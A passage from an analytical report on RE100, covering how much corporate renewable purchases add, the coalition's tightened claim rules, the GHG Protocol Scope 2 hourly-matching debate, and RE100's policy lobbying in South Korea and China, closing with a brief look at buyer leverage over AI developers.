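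The evidence suggests that the displaced share is high for the annual matching that RE100 accepts, at least in windy, sunny parts of America. The share is unlikely to be 100% for PPAs, because the model with the estimate closest to 100% leaves out the financing that PPAs provide. It is probably close to 100% for unbundled certificates from old plants. No study supports more exact numbers.

### RE100 members compared with other companies

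These estimates all cover corporate buying in general. Measuring RE100's own effect would also require knowing how much less its members would have bought without joining. The obvious test is to compare members with similar companies that did not join, but no credible study seems to have done this.

Two studies come close to addressing this question. *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress* tracked the targets, emissions and renewable purchases of 102 of the largest members of RE100 and the Science Based Targets initiative, but progress among members can't show what membership caused. In *The contribution of corporate initiatives to global renewable electricity deployment*, Egli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) traced the electricity purchases of RE100's members, then 315 companies, to 129 countries and other jurisdictions. They did this because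 members published only worldwide totals, which left the coalition's contribution to the energy transition unclear.

A simple comparison of RE100 members with non-members would mislead in either direction. Companies that already plan to buy renewable power are more likely to join, and a few had reached 100% before joining, which would make RE100 look more effective than it is. But Amazon, one of the world's largest corporate buyers, is not a member, so a comparison by volume could make membership look useless.

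A better study would compare companies of similar size, industry and location, some of which joined in, say, 2018 and others several years later, and would count contracts with unbuilt plants separately from certificates. It would need country-level purchasing data for both groups, including the years before they joined, and even some current members do not provide that. O'Shaughnessy notes that researchers have rarely tried statistical tests of voluntary buying, and he doubts they are feasible.

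Such a study would measure contracted supply but not the share of it that displaced other renewables. Members reported 75 TWh of PPA electricity in 2023. If RE100 had caused a quarter of those contracts and half of that output had displaced other renewables, the coalition would have added about 9 TWh through PPAs, or 1.7% of the electricity its reporting members used. Both fractions are guesses, and the available evidence cannot rule out a figure several times larger or one close to zero.

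## How the rules for a valid renewable claim were tightened

RE100 can't tell whether a purchase got a new plant built, so its rules rely on things it can check, such as when the plant opened and which grid it feeds. Climate Group revises these rules, called the technical criteria, every two years. It has used the last two rounds to exclude some of the purchases least likely to do any good. Climate Group gives these dates in its reporting guidance and its 2024 disclosure report:

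| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| 15-year limit on plant age | reporting years starting on or after 1 January 2024 |
| Narrower market boundaries | contracts taking effect on or after 1 January 2024 |
| Only recognised shares published | from the 2025 disclosure report |
| No credit for biomass burned alongside coal | reporting in 2027 |
| Every claim backed by a cancelled certificate | reporting in 2027 |

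### The 15-year limit

Climate Group's 2022 criteria set an age limit for plants, and members had time to change what they bought before it took effect. Under the limit, electricity mostly stopped counting towards a member's recognised share if the plant had opened more than 15 years ago and had not been substantially rebuilt since. The rule was clearly aimed at cheap certificates from old dams.

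A member can still use old plants for up to 15% of its electricity. The 15% applies to all the electricity the company uses, not just its renewable purchases, so a member with a recognised share of 42%, the average in the 2024 report, could get more than a third of its renewable electricity from old dams. For all 405 companies in that report, the allowance would come to about 82 TWh, compared with the roughly 99 TWh they bought from plants that were too old or of unknown age. Companies can't transfer unused allowance to each other, but many may have had little to change.

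The limit does not cover electricity that a company generates itself, buys from a plant on its own site or receives through a private cable, nor some of the renewable power that grids deliver by default. Contracts that took effect before 2024 are also exempt, as are purchases from a plant that the company has bought from since the plant opened. This last exemption makes sense because, without it, a 20-year PPA with a new wind farm would stop counting after 15 years, which would penalise the kind of purchase most likely to have helped get a new plant built. Climate Group adjusted the limit in its latest revision to give developers and buyers more certainty about such contracts.

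The share of purchases from plants under 15 years old rose from 53% to 63% in a year, probably in part because some members were preparing for the limit. But better reporting could explain much of the rise, since the share of purchases with a disclosed opening date went from 52% to 73% over the same year. If a company bought from the same 2015 wind farm in both years but gave its opening date only in the second, its purchases moved from "unknown" to "new" without any real change. The average age of the plants also rose, from 11 years to 13. Existing plants age a year every year, but a rush to newer ones should still have lowered the average.

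Buying from a newer plant does not prove additionality either. A firm that uses 100,000 MWh can buy 15,000 certificates from an old dam and 85,000 from wind farms that opened in 2013, pay about $2 for each, and have 100% of its electricity recognised as renewable. The wind farms had already been running for years before the firm's first purchase. Even a plant that opens next year may have taken a grid connection that another plant would have used.

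The limit could still help indirectly if enough buyers refused certificates from old plants, because those from newer plants would become scarcer and their price might rise enough to interest a developer. There was little sign of this in Texas, where certificates were still cheap nearly two years after the limit took effect. RE100's rule probably changed little there, because Green-e already had a 15-year limit in some markets.

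### Borders, coal plants and missing certificates

The narrower market boundary is meant to stop companies from claiming power that could hardly reach them. In an example from Climate Group's guidance, France and Germany belong to a single European market, but Ireland is a separate one. Ireland's existing power cables run to Britain, not the continent. A new contract with a French solar farm therefore can't cover a data centre in Dublin. The European market is still very large, and power can't always flow freely across it.

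Some coal plants burn wood or other biomass along with the coal, and members could claim part of the output as renewable. Climate Group decided to stop recognising these claims because it thinks co-firing is an inefficient way to clean up a grid and uses fuel that would do more good in heating. It also worries that co-firing helps keep plants open that still run mostly on coal. Paying for a co-fired plant's output could therefore increase emissions, which is worse than buying a certificate from an old dam that may have no effect.

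From 2027, members must also back their claims with cancelled certificates. In some markets they had relied on contracts alone, which makes it hard to rule out that a supplier sold the same MWh twice.

From the 2025 report on, Climate Group publishes only the renewable percentages it recognises, not those that members report. For 2020 and 2021, it published members' figures and added its own only when a company claimed 100% and fell short. For the next three reports, it published both for every member. Companies can no longer publicise an unchecked number in an official table, but readers also lose the simplest way to compare claims with evidence. A new breakdown partly makes up for this by showing how much of each member's claim failed because of old plants, missing country data or other problems.

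RE100 does not require hourly matching. Members that report it get extra credit in the annual table, but this does not raise their recognised share.

### What the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed

The main benefit a company gets from buying certificates is a lower market-based Scope 2 figure, which is calculated under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules. If those rules change, many purchases that satisfy RE100 could do much less to lower that figure. The consequences would extend well beyond RE100. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* points out that disclosure laws in the EU, Britain and California draw on the Protocol's standards.

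GHG Protocol's current Scope 2 guidance dates from 2015. According to its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), it formally began to update the guidance in 2022, and a working group of about 45 experts spent two years on the proposals. The public could comment from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026.

The proposals kept both the location-based and the market-based methods. Under the market-based method, large companies would have to match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The power would also have to be deliverable, meaning it could plausibly reach where the company uses it.

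With hourly matching, a company that buys only solar power could claim a much smaller renewable share. Suppose a firm uses 10 MWh every hour and has a contract with a solar farm on the same grid. The farm generates 30 MWh an hour for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen. The firm's use and the farm's output are both 240 MWh a day, so with annual matching the firm is 100% renewable. With hourly matching it can claim only the 10 MWh it uses in each sunny hour, which comes to 80 MWh a day, or 33% of its use.

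The firm's reported emissions would change even more. At present, companies can often use the grid average for electricity they haven't matched. The proposal would make them use the residual mix or, where nobody publishes one, the emissions rate of fossil-fuel plants. If those plants emit 0.7 tonnes per MWh, the firm's market-based emissions would rise from zero to about 41,000 tonnes a year. Its location-based emissions, which ignore its solar contract, are only 35,000 tonnes on a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes per MWh. The market-based figure would therefore be higher, even though it counts the contract, which covers a third of the firm's use.

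The deliverability requirement would mostly affect companies that buy far from where they operate. Texas has a largely separate grid and supplies a large part of America's voluntary certificates. RE100 treats North America as a single market, so a company can use Texan certificates for all its offices in New York, but it probably could not do so under the proposal.

A third change would limit claims on plants that customers already pay for through compulsory charges, such as many subsidised wind farms and publicly owned dams. Each customer could claim its share of the output, but a big company could not buy up everyone else's. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reports that respondents in Japan, Taiwan and Malaysia were worried, because subsidised plants supply most of the certificates available there. RE100 has been recruiting mainly in Asia, so the change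 could hurt many of its newer members. But these are also some of the weakest claims, because a plant that the government has already paid for doesn't need a company's certificate money to get built.

The proposal included several concessions. Most companies would be exempt from hourly matching because they are too small, and companies without hourly data could use a standard profile of electricity use. Existing long-term contracts could keep counting under a legacy clause.

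In a separate consultation, *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), GHG Protocol asked how to estimate the effect of individual projects on emissions. A company would compare a grid's emissions with and without a project, such as a new battery, and report the difference outside Scope 2. This comes closer to measuring additionality than any version of Scope 2 does, but the result is always an estimate.

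### The case for hourly matching

Hourly matching would stop companies from falsely claiming that their factories run on solar power at midnight, which is a good argument for it even if it doesn't cut emissions. Supporters also expect companies to pay for batteries and other ways to supply power at night, as they did in the western model. Zero emissions would be hard to reach, so getting close would be an achievement.

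Google is the best-known corporate supporter of hourly matching. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes Google's use of granular certificates, which record the hour in which a plant generated the power. Google has spent years preparing for a rule that its competitors would find harder to meet. But its own claim to 100% renewable electricity rests on annual matching, so it would presumably have to report a lower number too.

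RECS, an association for the certificate market, objects that hourly percentages can mislead. Two companies might both report 50% hourly matching even though one covers the hours with plenty of wind and sun and the other covers the hours when clean power is scarce. Covering the scarce hours is much harder and more useful.

A bigger weakness is that the proposal did not require new plants. In the American modelling, hourly matching by companies that made up a tenth of business demand had very little effect if they could use existing plants. The limit on claiming subsidised and publicly owned plants would partly address this weakness. Some respondents wanted to go further and allow claims only from newer projects, as RE100 now mostly does.

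### Counting tonnes instead of megawatt-hours

The Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that includes Amazon, Meta and General Motors, thinks the rules should count the emissions a purchase avoids rather than the MWh bought. A MWh of new solar power avoids far more emissions on a grid full of coal plants than in California at noon. If companies can buy only where they operate, much of their money will go to grids that are already fairly clean.

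Avila, He and colleagues (2025), in *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization*, set out the mathematics of this approach. All of them work for Meta. They use the marginal emissions rate, which is the rise in the whole grid's emissions when one place uses one more MWh:

emissions from consumption = electricity used × marginal rate where the company uses it

A company can apply the same kind of rate to the output of the plants it has contracts with. If it uses 100,000 MWh where the marginal rate is 0.4 tonnes per MWh, it has 40,000 tonnes of emissions to match. A solar farm on a coal-heavy grid with a rate of 0.8 would need to generate only 50,000 MWh to match them.

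These rates can differ a lot from the grid average. In one of the Meta researchers' examples, a data centre uses 45 MWh an hour. It gets 15 MWh from a clean generator and 30 MWh from a generator that emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, so the average is 0.6 tonnes per MWh. Because a power line is full, delivering one more MWh to the data centre requires the dirty generator to produce 2 MWh more and the clean one to produce 1 MWh less. The marginal rate is therefore 1.8 tonnes per MWh, three times the average.

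A marginal emissions rate describes the grid with its current plants, which is why emissions matching did no better than annual matching in the model of the western United States. Emissions matching looks most convincing on grids where developers would otherwise build little renewable power.

It would also let Amazon and Meta keep distant wind and solar farms in their accounts. A strict deliverability rule would exclude new contracts for plants on grids where the companies have no operations.

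### The case for keeping annual matching

Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric warned GHG Protocol in a letter that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean energy, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol that tougher Scope 2 reporting*. Amazon belongs to both this camp and the previous one because both oppose compulsory hourly matching.

Their best argument is that a strict rule helps only if companies keep buying clean electricity. These purchases are voluntary, and a company that can't reach 100%, or can't afford to, may stop trying. Emissions would be no lower than before, on Gagnon and Brown's figures, if a switch to hourly matching made two-fifths of buyers quit. Nobody knows how many would. The comparison also makes current annual matching look better than it is, because it assumes companies buy much more expensive certificates than most of them do.

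Many respondents to the consultation also worried about the work of getting hourly data from utilities and registries and having it audited. Others thought narrow boundaries would make PPAs less attractive and keep money away from the grids that need it most. These objections are fair for PPAs but much less persuasive for $2 certificates from existing plants, because a company that stopped buying those would take very little away from the grid.

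### Dropping the market-based method

Some critics would abolish market-based accounting. Companies would report only location-based emissions, which they can lower by using less electricity or moving to a cleaner grid. A firm could no longer cut its reported emissions by 40,000 tonnes by spending $200,000 on certificates.

This is the simplest of the proposals and the hardest to game. But it gives a company almost no credit for a PPA that got a wind farm built, because the new plant only slightly changes the grid average. Critics can answer that the company should report the wind farm's estimated effect on emissions separately.

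Few large buyers seem likely to campaign for this. Microsoft's location-based Scope 2 emissions for 2025 were more than four times its market-based figure.

All four positions stem from a disagreement about what Scope 2 is for. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) found that some respondents saw Scope 2 as a way to change the electricity system, while others wanted a neutral record of a company's emissions. Evidence about which rule gets more plants built matters a lot to the first group but little to the second.

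### How companies responded

GHG Protocol received 1,072 responses from 56 countries. Argus Media gives these results, in per cent of those who answered each question:

| Proposal | For | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly matching | 22 | 70 | 7 |
| Deliverability | 30 | 59 | 11 |
| Limits on claiming subsidised and mandated supply | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| Exemptions from hourly matching | 76 | 14 | 9 |

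About 90% also supported the legacy clause. Respondents liked the exceptions much better than the rule.

Companies made up 43% of the respondents, and only 12% of those companies favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Non-profits and academics were about evenly split. The respondents were not a representative sample, because anyone could respond, and many of the companies had renewable claims they could lose. AI developers that already met an old safety condition would have a similar reason to oppose a stricter one.

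The result still matters because these people would have to keep buying under the new rules. Tim Mohin, GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that a plurality wanted a more rigorous standard. That may be true, but most of these buyers evidently did not want the one proposed.

### How many companies would fall behind their targets

*Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025), by Anders Bjørn and two co-authors, estimates how stricter rules would affect companies' accounts. For 206 companies, it removes the certificates that would become invalid under three restrictions: the plant must be close enough, the plant must be new enough, and the certificate must come from a PPA.

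Without the restrictions, 28% of the companies were behind on their climate targets in 2022. Applying all three would raise that share to 50%, or about 45 more companies.

The effect on total emissions was much smaller, with the companies' combined cut in Scope 2 emissions falling from 21% to 17%. Many may have been only just on track, so that losing a few certificates put them behind. A few companies did better under the stricter rules because they had replaced doubtful certificates with valid ones over the years.

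The study did not test hourly matching, so it can't show how many companies would miss their targets under the October 2025 proposal. The PPA restriction was not part of that proposal, and it would be very hard for RE100 members to meet because they get only about a quarter of their renewable electricity through PPAs.

### Where the revision stood at the end of 2026

The 2015 rules still apply. In July 2026, GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several market-based approaches based on different ideas of how companies can cut emissions. The working group was due to meet again in September to look for a compromise. Trellis reports that the group would also reconsider how companies can report the effects of their projects, which pleased supporters of emissions matching.

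A compromise could easily disappoint both sides. Some respondents already thought the exemptions would weaken the October 2025 proposal too much, while others thought the proposal would drive buyers away even with them.

GHG Protocol is also merging its corporate standard with that of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans a joint consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard in the last quarter of 2028. Climate Group had earlier expected new Scope 2 rules in 2027.

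The delay is also discouraging purchases. John Powers, a former Schneider Electric executive, told Trellis that fewer companies were signing PPAs in 2026, partly because of high prices and partly because they wanted to know the rules first. A company has good reason to hesitate over a 15-year contract that might stop counting after two years, although the legacy clause is meant to remove that risk.

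Rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, may affect companies sooner. The initiative has left hourly matching optional for now, but Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that its new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. A company could keep its annual claim of 100% but have to publish a much lower hourly figure alongside it.

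### The 24/7 Carbon-Free Coalition

Climate Group launched a separate coalition for hourly matching on 23 June 2026. According to BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026), its members include AstraZeneca, Unilever and Google. They have committed to measure and report their hourly matched electricity use in at least one market within two years.

This is a much smaller commitment than RE100's. A member could choose its easiest market, report that it matched 40% of its electricity there, and still meet the commitment. But a company needs hourly data before it can raise that share, and few have collected it. The coalition also asks for carbon-free rather than renewable electricity, so nuclear power, which RE100 excludes, can help meet demand at night.

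## What RE100's lobbying of governments achieved

Stricter rules for claims do little for a company that can't buy renewable power where it operates. Climate Group tries to solve that problem by lobbying governments. It wrote in its 2024 disclosure report that "the central driver for RE100 is to deliver effective policy change." It asks governments for fair price competition with fossil fuels, higher national targets, PPAs open to buyers of all sizes, green tariffs, support for self-generation and a reliable certificate system.

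Lobbying governments makes sense because a successful campaign could matter more than anything RE100's members buy. At most one plant depends on a PPA that a member signs, but if a country legalises PPAs, any company there can sign one, whether or not it belongs to RE100.

RE100's influence on governments is also much harder to trace, because dozens of groups may have asked for the same law. In its May 2026 impact report, Climate Group credits RE100 with influencing at least five policies, targets and tariffs in 2025. Much of its evidence is that a government acted "in line with" an RE100 recommendation, which doesn't show that RE100 persuaded the government to act.

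### Why a government might listen

A shortage of renewable power can reduce a country's exports. For example, a foreign brand that wants all its suppliers to use renewable electricity can switch from a Korean parts maker that can't get any to one in Vietnam, where RE100 members already get 58% of their electricity from renewables. Carbon tariffs add some pressure, although the EU's covers goods such as steel and cement but not computer chips.

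Companies can also build their next factory or data centre elsewhere, and Korean officials seem to take this possibility seriously. In August 2026 the energy ministry met Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, Google and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML to discuss renewable supply, as 황 (2026) reported in *기후부, 삼성·SK하이닉스·구글·ASML과 재생에너지 조달 논의*. A senior official said the aim was to make Korea an attractive place for advanced industries to invest.

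When RE100 lobbies a government, it can name the companies that want renewable electricity and state how much they need. Its members in South Korea use more than 60 TWh a year, about 10% of the country's electricity, according to Climate Group's *RE100 urges Korean ministers to strengthen competitiveness through renewables* (2025). They get only 12% of it from renewable sources, which leaves about 53 TWh. Supplying that from solar would take roughly 40 GW of new panels, about as much as the country's entire renewable capacity now. This assumes that the panels run at 15% of capacity on average, so each gigawatt generates about 1.3 TWh a year.

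A list like this could also encourage developers. Japan's Ministry of the Environment thinks it quite possible that stronger signals from buyers, such as joining RE100, would make the renewable energy market more active and lower prices.

But a pledge doesn't commit a company to buy renewable power right away. Members from Asia and the Pacific aim for 100% renewable electricity by 2041 on average, so a government that does nothing this year won't lose many of them next year. A company also can't easily move a chip factory that cost billions of dollars, so its threat to invest elsewhere is more convincing for plants it hasn't built yet.

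### South Korea before the 2025 election

More RE100 members report trouble buying renewable power in South Korea than in any other market, and Climate Group has lobbied there for years. When seven companies from the SK conglomerate joined RE100 in December 2020, Climate Group presented the government with six demands, as Moon reported in *SK Officially Joins RE100*. One was a market in which companies of all sizes could buy directly from renewable suppliers. Parliament legalised direct power purchase agreements the next year. The timing is consistent with the lobbying having helped, but large exporters wanted the same change, so it is hard to say how much RE100 contributed.

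Climate Group's *Our work in South Korea* lists two more successes, both from 2023. In January the government dealt with "double charging", which had made PPAs more expensive. In March it published a climate plan that included wording copied from RE100's policy messages.

The copied wording is weak evidence of influence, because the same government had just cut its 2030 target for renewable and related energy from 30.2% of electricity generation to 21.6%. That July, Gyeonggi province announced solar deals for its industrial parks and contrasted them with the lower national target, according to Smart City Korea's *Gyeonggi-do, on the 17th, an industrial complex RE8 investment agreement* (2023).

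President Yoon Suk-yeol preferred nuclear power, and in a speech at the United Nations in September 2023 he proposed an international alliance for carbon-free energy. The idea, which Koreans nicknamed CF100, would count nuclear power and hydrogen as well as renewables. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, both RE100 members, joined the alliance.

They had a practical reason to do so, since nuclear plants supplied about 30% of Korea's electricity and renewables about a tenth. But a claim on a reactor that has run for 20 years has the same weakness as a certificate from an old dam. CF100 also did not help suppliers whose foreign customers specifically wanted renewable electricity.

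### Lee's speech and the 100 GW target

South Korea's national policy changed after an election that RE100 did nothing to bring about. Yoon lost office because he declared martial law in December 2024, and Lee Jae-myung won the election to replace him in June 2025. In his inaugural speech, Lee promised to improve "corporate competitiveness through RE100". His government then set a target of 100 GW of renewable capacity by 2030.

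Climate Group claims in its impact report that members' demand and its own policy work "translated into" this target. The timing only partly supports that claim. A month before the speech, Ollie Wilson, the head of RE100, asked on Korean television for renewables to reach at least 33% of generation by 2030. But most of the campaign described in the report came after Lee took office, including a letter to ministers and a newspaper advertisement in August, and a meeting with presidential secretaries in September.

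Lee had also raised RE100 long before, in a televised debate during the 2022 presidential campaign. He asked Yoon what he would do about it, and Yoon had to ask what it was.

The target is also well below what RE100 wanted. The government expects 100 GW to supply at least 20% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 11.4% last year, according to Modern Power Systems. The target is still 22 GW higher than the previous government's plan for 78 GW. If the extra capacity were all solar, it would generate about 29 TWh a year.

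Lee had plenty of other reasons to want this. Korea imports most of its fuel, solar panels have become much cheaper, and chip factories and AI data centres need more power. A draft plan for 220 GW by 2040 ties the expansion to demand from chips and AI, as 이 (2026) reported in *2040년 220GW e에너지 빅뱅 전략*. S&P Global reported just after the election that Lee proposed to get 40% of electricity from renewables by 2035, and analysts already doubted that he could meet all his commitments.

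RE100's influence is clearest in how Koreans argue for renewable power. In January 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a conservative lobby for the country's big conglomerates, used RE100's survey to ask for 20 policy changes, including financial incentives for companies that buy power directly from generators. These requests were close to the policies RE100 itself advocates. The Korea Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 firms participating in RE100 initiative face difficulties* (2026) described the 183 companies surveyed as South Korean, but they are probably members that operate there, since only just over 30 have their headquarters in the country.

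CEBA, another buyers' group, co-hosted a meeting with Korea's vice minister for energy in February 2026, according to its press release *Corporates Pledge Support of Clean Energy Goals in South Korea* (2026). Companies such as Samsung can also speak to ministers without RE100's help. RE100 probably made renewable power a more respectable business issue, but the evidence does not show that the 100 GW target would have been lower without RE100.

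### What South Korea had enacted and built by late 2026

In October 2026 South Korea had less than 40 GW of renewable capacity, as 이 (2026) reported in *출범 1년 기후부, 재생에너지 가속 페달*. It needed more than 60 GW of additional capacity in just over four years to reach 100 GW. Kim Sung-hwan, the climate and energy minister, expected to add at least 10 GW of solar a year from 2027. Four years at that rate would bring the total to about 80 GW, so wind farms or much faster solar construction would have to provide the other 20 GW.

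| Measure | Progress | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200-metre cap on how far solar farms must be from homes | Cabinet approved it in August 2026 | More sites for new plants |
| Law on solar panels above farmland | Parliament passed it in May 2026 | More sites for new plants |
| 20-year fixed-price contracts | Parliament passed the law in August 2026; auctions start in 2027 | Easier loans for new plants |
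| No minimum size for on-site PPAs | In place by early 2026 | Small new plants at factories |
| PPA brokerage market | Still planned in August 2026 | Easier to find a contract |
| RE100 industrial parks | Parliament had not passed the bill by late August 2026 | None so far |

The new contracts are probably the most important reform. Korea had required large generators to supply a share of renewable power, and many met the requirement by buying certificates. On 20 August 2026, parliament voted to phase this system out as part of a package of seven bills, according to 법무법인 세종's *재생에너지 대전환을 위한 기후에너지환경 관련 법률안 7개 국회 통과* (2026). Developers will instead compete for 20-year contracts at a fixed price. They will also get grid connection rights when they win a contract, so that stalled projects tie up less of the grid, according to 이데일리's *재생에너지 ‘20년 고정가격 계약’ 도입…내년부터 경쟁입찰* (2026).

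These contracts should help developers borrow for the same reason a PPA does. But they don't need a corporate buyer, and they may make it harder for RE100 members to claim renewable power, even if Korea ends up with many more renewable plants. New projects that don't qualify by the end of 2026 can't get the old tradable certificates. The law firm Shin & Kim expects a new type of certificate to support RE100 claims, but isn't sure companies will be able to trade it.

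Climate Group calls the change to on-site PPAs "a distinct win", and it matches one of RE100's recommendations. A factory can now sign a contract for a small set of solar panels on its own site. Those panels would usually be new, so the reform can add renewable generation as well as make it easier for companies to claim they use renewable power. But rooftop panels can supply only a little of the electricity a chip plant uses.

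The industrial parks named after RE100 have made the least progress. In July 2025 Lee ordered a special law and large electricity discounts for them, according to Asia Economy's *President Lee Jae Myung Orders "Devise Bold Electricity Discount Measures"*. The plan was to put factories near the wind and solar farms of the southwest, where there is surplus power. A member of Lee's party introduced the bill that October and hoped to pass it in the same session.

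The bill was still not law in late August 2026. 이데일리 reported that the ruling party was considering merging it with a wider bill on special economic zones, because the opposition thought the two bills favoured the southwest. Parliament had not begun to review the zones bill by 27 November, as 정 (2026) reported in *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다*. At Saemangeum on the west coast, a task force that included Hyundai began preparing a bid to become one of the first parks only in September, according to 김양근 (2026) in *전북도, 새만금 RE100 산업거점 조성 속도낸다*.

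Some Korean politicians have also used the name for parks that would break RE100's rules, and RE100 can't control how they use it. *RE100 산단, 원자력을 둘러싼 개념 충돌* (이유범, 2026) reports that environmental groups in Yeosu objected in May 2026 when local election candidates promised an "RE100" park with small nuclear reactors.

Government financing may do more than the parks to get plants built. In October 2026 the government announced a ten-year green investment programme of 1 quadrillion won (about $750 billion), mostly from state-run financial institutions. The programme also covers steel, batteries and electric cars, so only part of the money will go to power plants and the grid. Lee again presented the transition as a way to "secure international competitiveness", according to *Korea to accelerate renewable energy expansion to 100GW by 2030* (Yi, 2026). RE100 had made a similar argument, but by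 then so had nearly everyone else who wanted the policy.

### China's certificates

China gives better evidence that RE100's lobbying can change a policy, because RE100 objected to specific flaws and the government fixed them. China launched its green electricity certificates in 2017. A wind farm could sell a certificate for one MWh to a factory, which then reported zero emissions for that electricity. It could also sell a carbon credit for the same MWh to an airline, which subtracted the avoided emissions from its own total, so both buyers claimed the same benefit. The certificates also had no expiry date, so a company could use a very old one to cover this year's electricity.

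RE100 described these problems in a 2020 assessment and accepted Chinese certificates only with extra proof that nobody had counted the output twice. China Policy's *RE100 recognises the PRC's green electricity certificates* reports that these conditions led many Chinese companies to buy international certificates instead. That gave the government a practical reason to consider a foreign coalition's objections.

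The fixes came in stages:

- In August 2023 the government made its own certificate the only official way to track renewable electricity use, according to Orrick's *China Lays Out New Scheme for Green Electricity Certificate* (2023).
- In September 2024 it gave certificates a validity period of two years. It also made offshore wind and solar thermal projects choose between certificates and carbon credits, and kept other projects out of the carbon-credit market.
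- On 8 May 2025 RE100 dropped its extra conditions and fully recognised the certificates.

Climate Group says the National Energy Administration based its changes on RE100's criteria. Chinese officials have not explicitly confirmed this, but Wan Jinsong, the agency's deputy head, called the recognition a "landmark achievement", according to People's Daily's *China's green system wins key approval* (2025).

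China had other reasons to act. Officials wanted foreign recognition because more countries were putting a carbon price on imports, as Liu (2025) reported in *GECs seen as key to boosting green progress*. China also relaunched its carbon-credit market in 2024 and needed to separate credits from certificates anyway. RE100 is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole overhaul, but much more likely to have influenced the details, since the government fixed the exact faults RE100 had been raising with a Chinese state institute for years.

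The reform mainly made renewable-electricity claims more reliable and easier to make. China was already building renewable plants extremely fast before the September rules, adding 134 GW of capacity in the first half of 2024. It generated 3,460 TWh of renewable electricity that year, according to Eco-Business' *As prices surge, what next for China’s green power certificates?*. RE100 members' recognised renewable electricity in China came to about 45 TWh a year, or about 1.3% of that total.

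The new rules could still have some effect on supply. Owners of conventional hydropower plants from before 2023 can't sell their certificates, and the two-year limit stops a large stock of old certificates from building up. If these restrictions keep certificate prices high, the extra income might make a few marginal projects worth building.

### Taiwan, Thailand and Japan

Climate Group's other examples from Asia are weaker and come mainly from its own impact report. In Taiwan, companies had no green tariff until 2025, when RE30 became available. Climate Group says RE30 fits RE100's recommendations and gives members more flexibility, but does not say how much of the electricity comes from plants that the tariff helped to build.

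Thailand introduced a green tariff in 2025 that supplies electricity with certificates from large state-run plants. This makes it easier for companies to claim renewable power but is unlikely to add much renewable generation, because the state was running those plants anyway. A second version, planned for 2026, is far more promising because it would let companies buy from new sources. The Thai industry ministry said it wanted to "promote RE100", but RE100 probably had little influence on the first tariff's design, since it held its launch event in Thailand only in 2025.

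In Japan, RE100 and a local business group asked the economy ministry to adapt the country's certificates to companies' needs. Senior officials "signalled a willingness to explore potential adjustments". This response shows that the groups have useful access to policymakers, but it is not yet a reform.

### Members that lobbied the other way

Some RE100 members have opposed climate policies themselves or paid trade associations that did. In 2021 the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, two of the country's most powerful business lobbies, campaigned against a spending bill proposed by Democrats in Congress that included large subsidies for clean electricity. Microsoft belonged to the Chamber, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, belonged to the Roundtable.

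Both associations objected mainly to the bill's tax increases. Apple had publicly called for a national clean-electricity standard, so it would be unfair to say the company opposed clean power. But a company can't easily fund a campaign against only the taxes in a bill, because if the bill fails, its subsidies fail too.

The Chamber also opposed the smaller bill that became law in 2022, which contained the generous tax credits for wind and solar farms that Congress cut back in 2025. If the bill had been defeated, a member company's share of the harm could have outweighed all the good done by its renewable-energy certificates.

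Carmakers provide more direct examples. General Motors joined RE100 in 2016. Three years later it sided with the Trump administration in a court case over California's right to set stricter emission rules for cars. Its industry coalition argued that manufacturers needed a single national standard. General Motors withdrew from the case in November 2020, after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote that the company's goals for electric cars matched those of Biden and California.

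BMW, another member, opposed the EU's plan to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2035. Oliver Zipse, then its chief executive, argued that the plan would make European carmakers depend on Chinese batteries and that the law should allow several technologies.

None of these cases clearly breaks members' promise not to lobby for fossil fuels or against renewable electricity. The two carmakers were fighting rules about cars, and the American associations would probably say they were fighting taxes. The promise is so narrow that a company can keep it while helping to defeat a law that would get far more wind and solar farms built than its own purchases will.

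## What leverage AI buyers have over AI developers

As of December 2026, no private group of companies appears to have announced an RE100-style commitment to buy only from frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) that follow stated safety practices. A few large customers could have a secret informal arrangement, but a threat to stop buying works better when other developers and buyers know about it.

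The closest private effort is about sharing information. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, proposed a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Members would have to notify customers within a set time, such as 72 hours. The alliance does not seem to have proposed that anyone stop buying from developers that don't take part.

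Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set the conditions when it gave a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple and JPMorganChase, early access to its Mythos Preview model. They could use it only to find and fix security flaws, as Singh described in ProMarket. Public bodies have gone further than companies. More than 300 American public agencies joined the GovAI Coalition, and they had more success getting suppliers to fill in a standard fact sheet when they asked together than when they asked alone, as Sharma and Adler wrote in *The Power of the Collective Purse* (2024).

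*AI Governance through Markets* (2025), one of several published proposals, argues that large buyers could shape AI development through their procurement standards, and compares this with the notice that American companies must file before selling many medical devices. The comparison overstates the buyers' leverage, because a company that skips the notice can't legally sell its device to anyone, while a developer that refuses a buyer's terms loses only that buyer.

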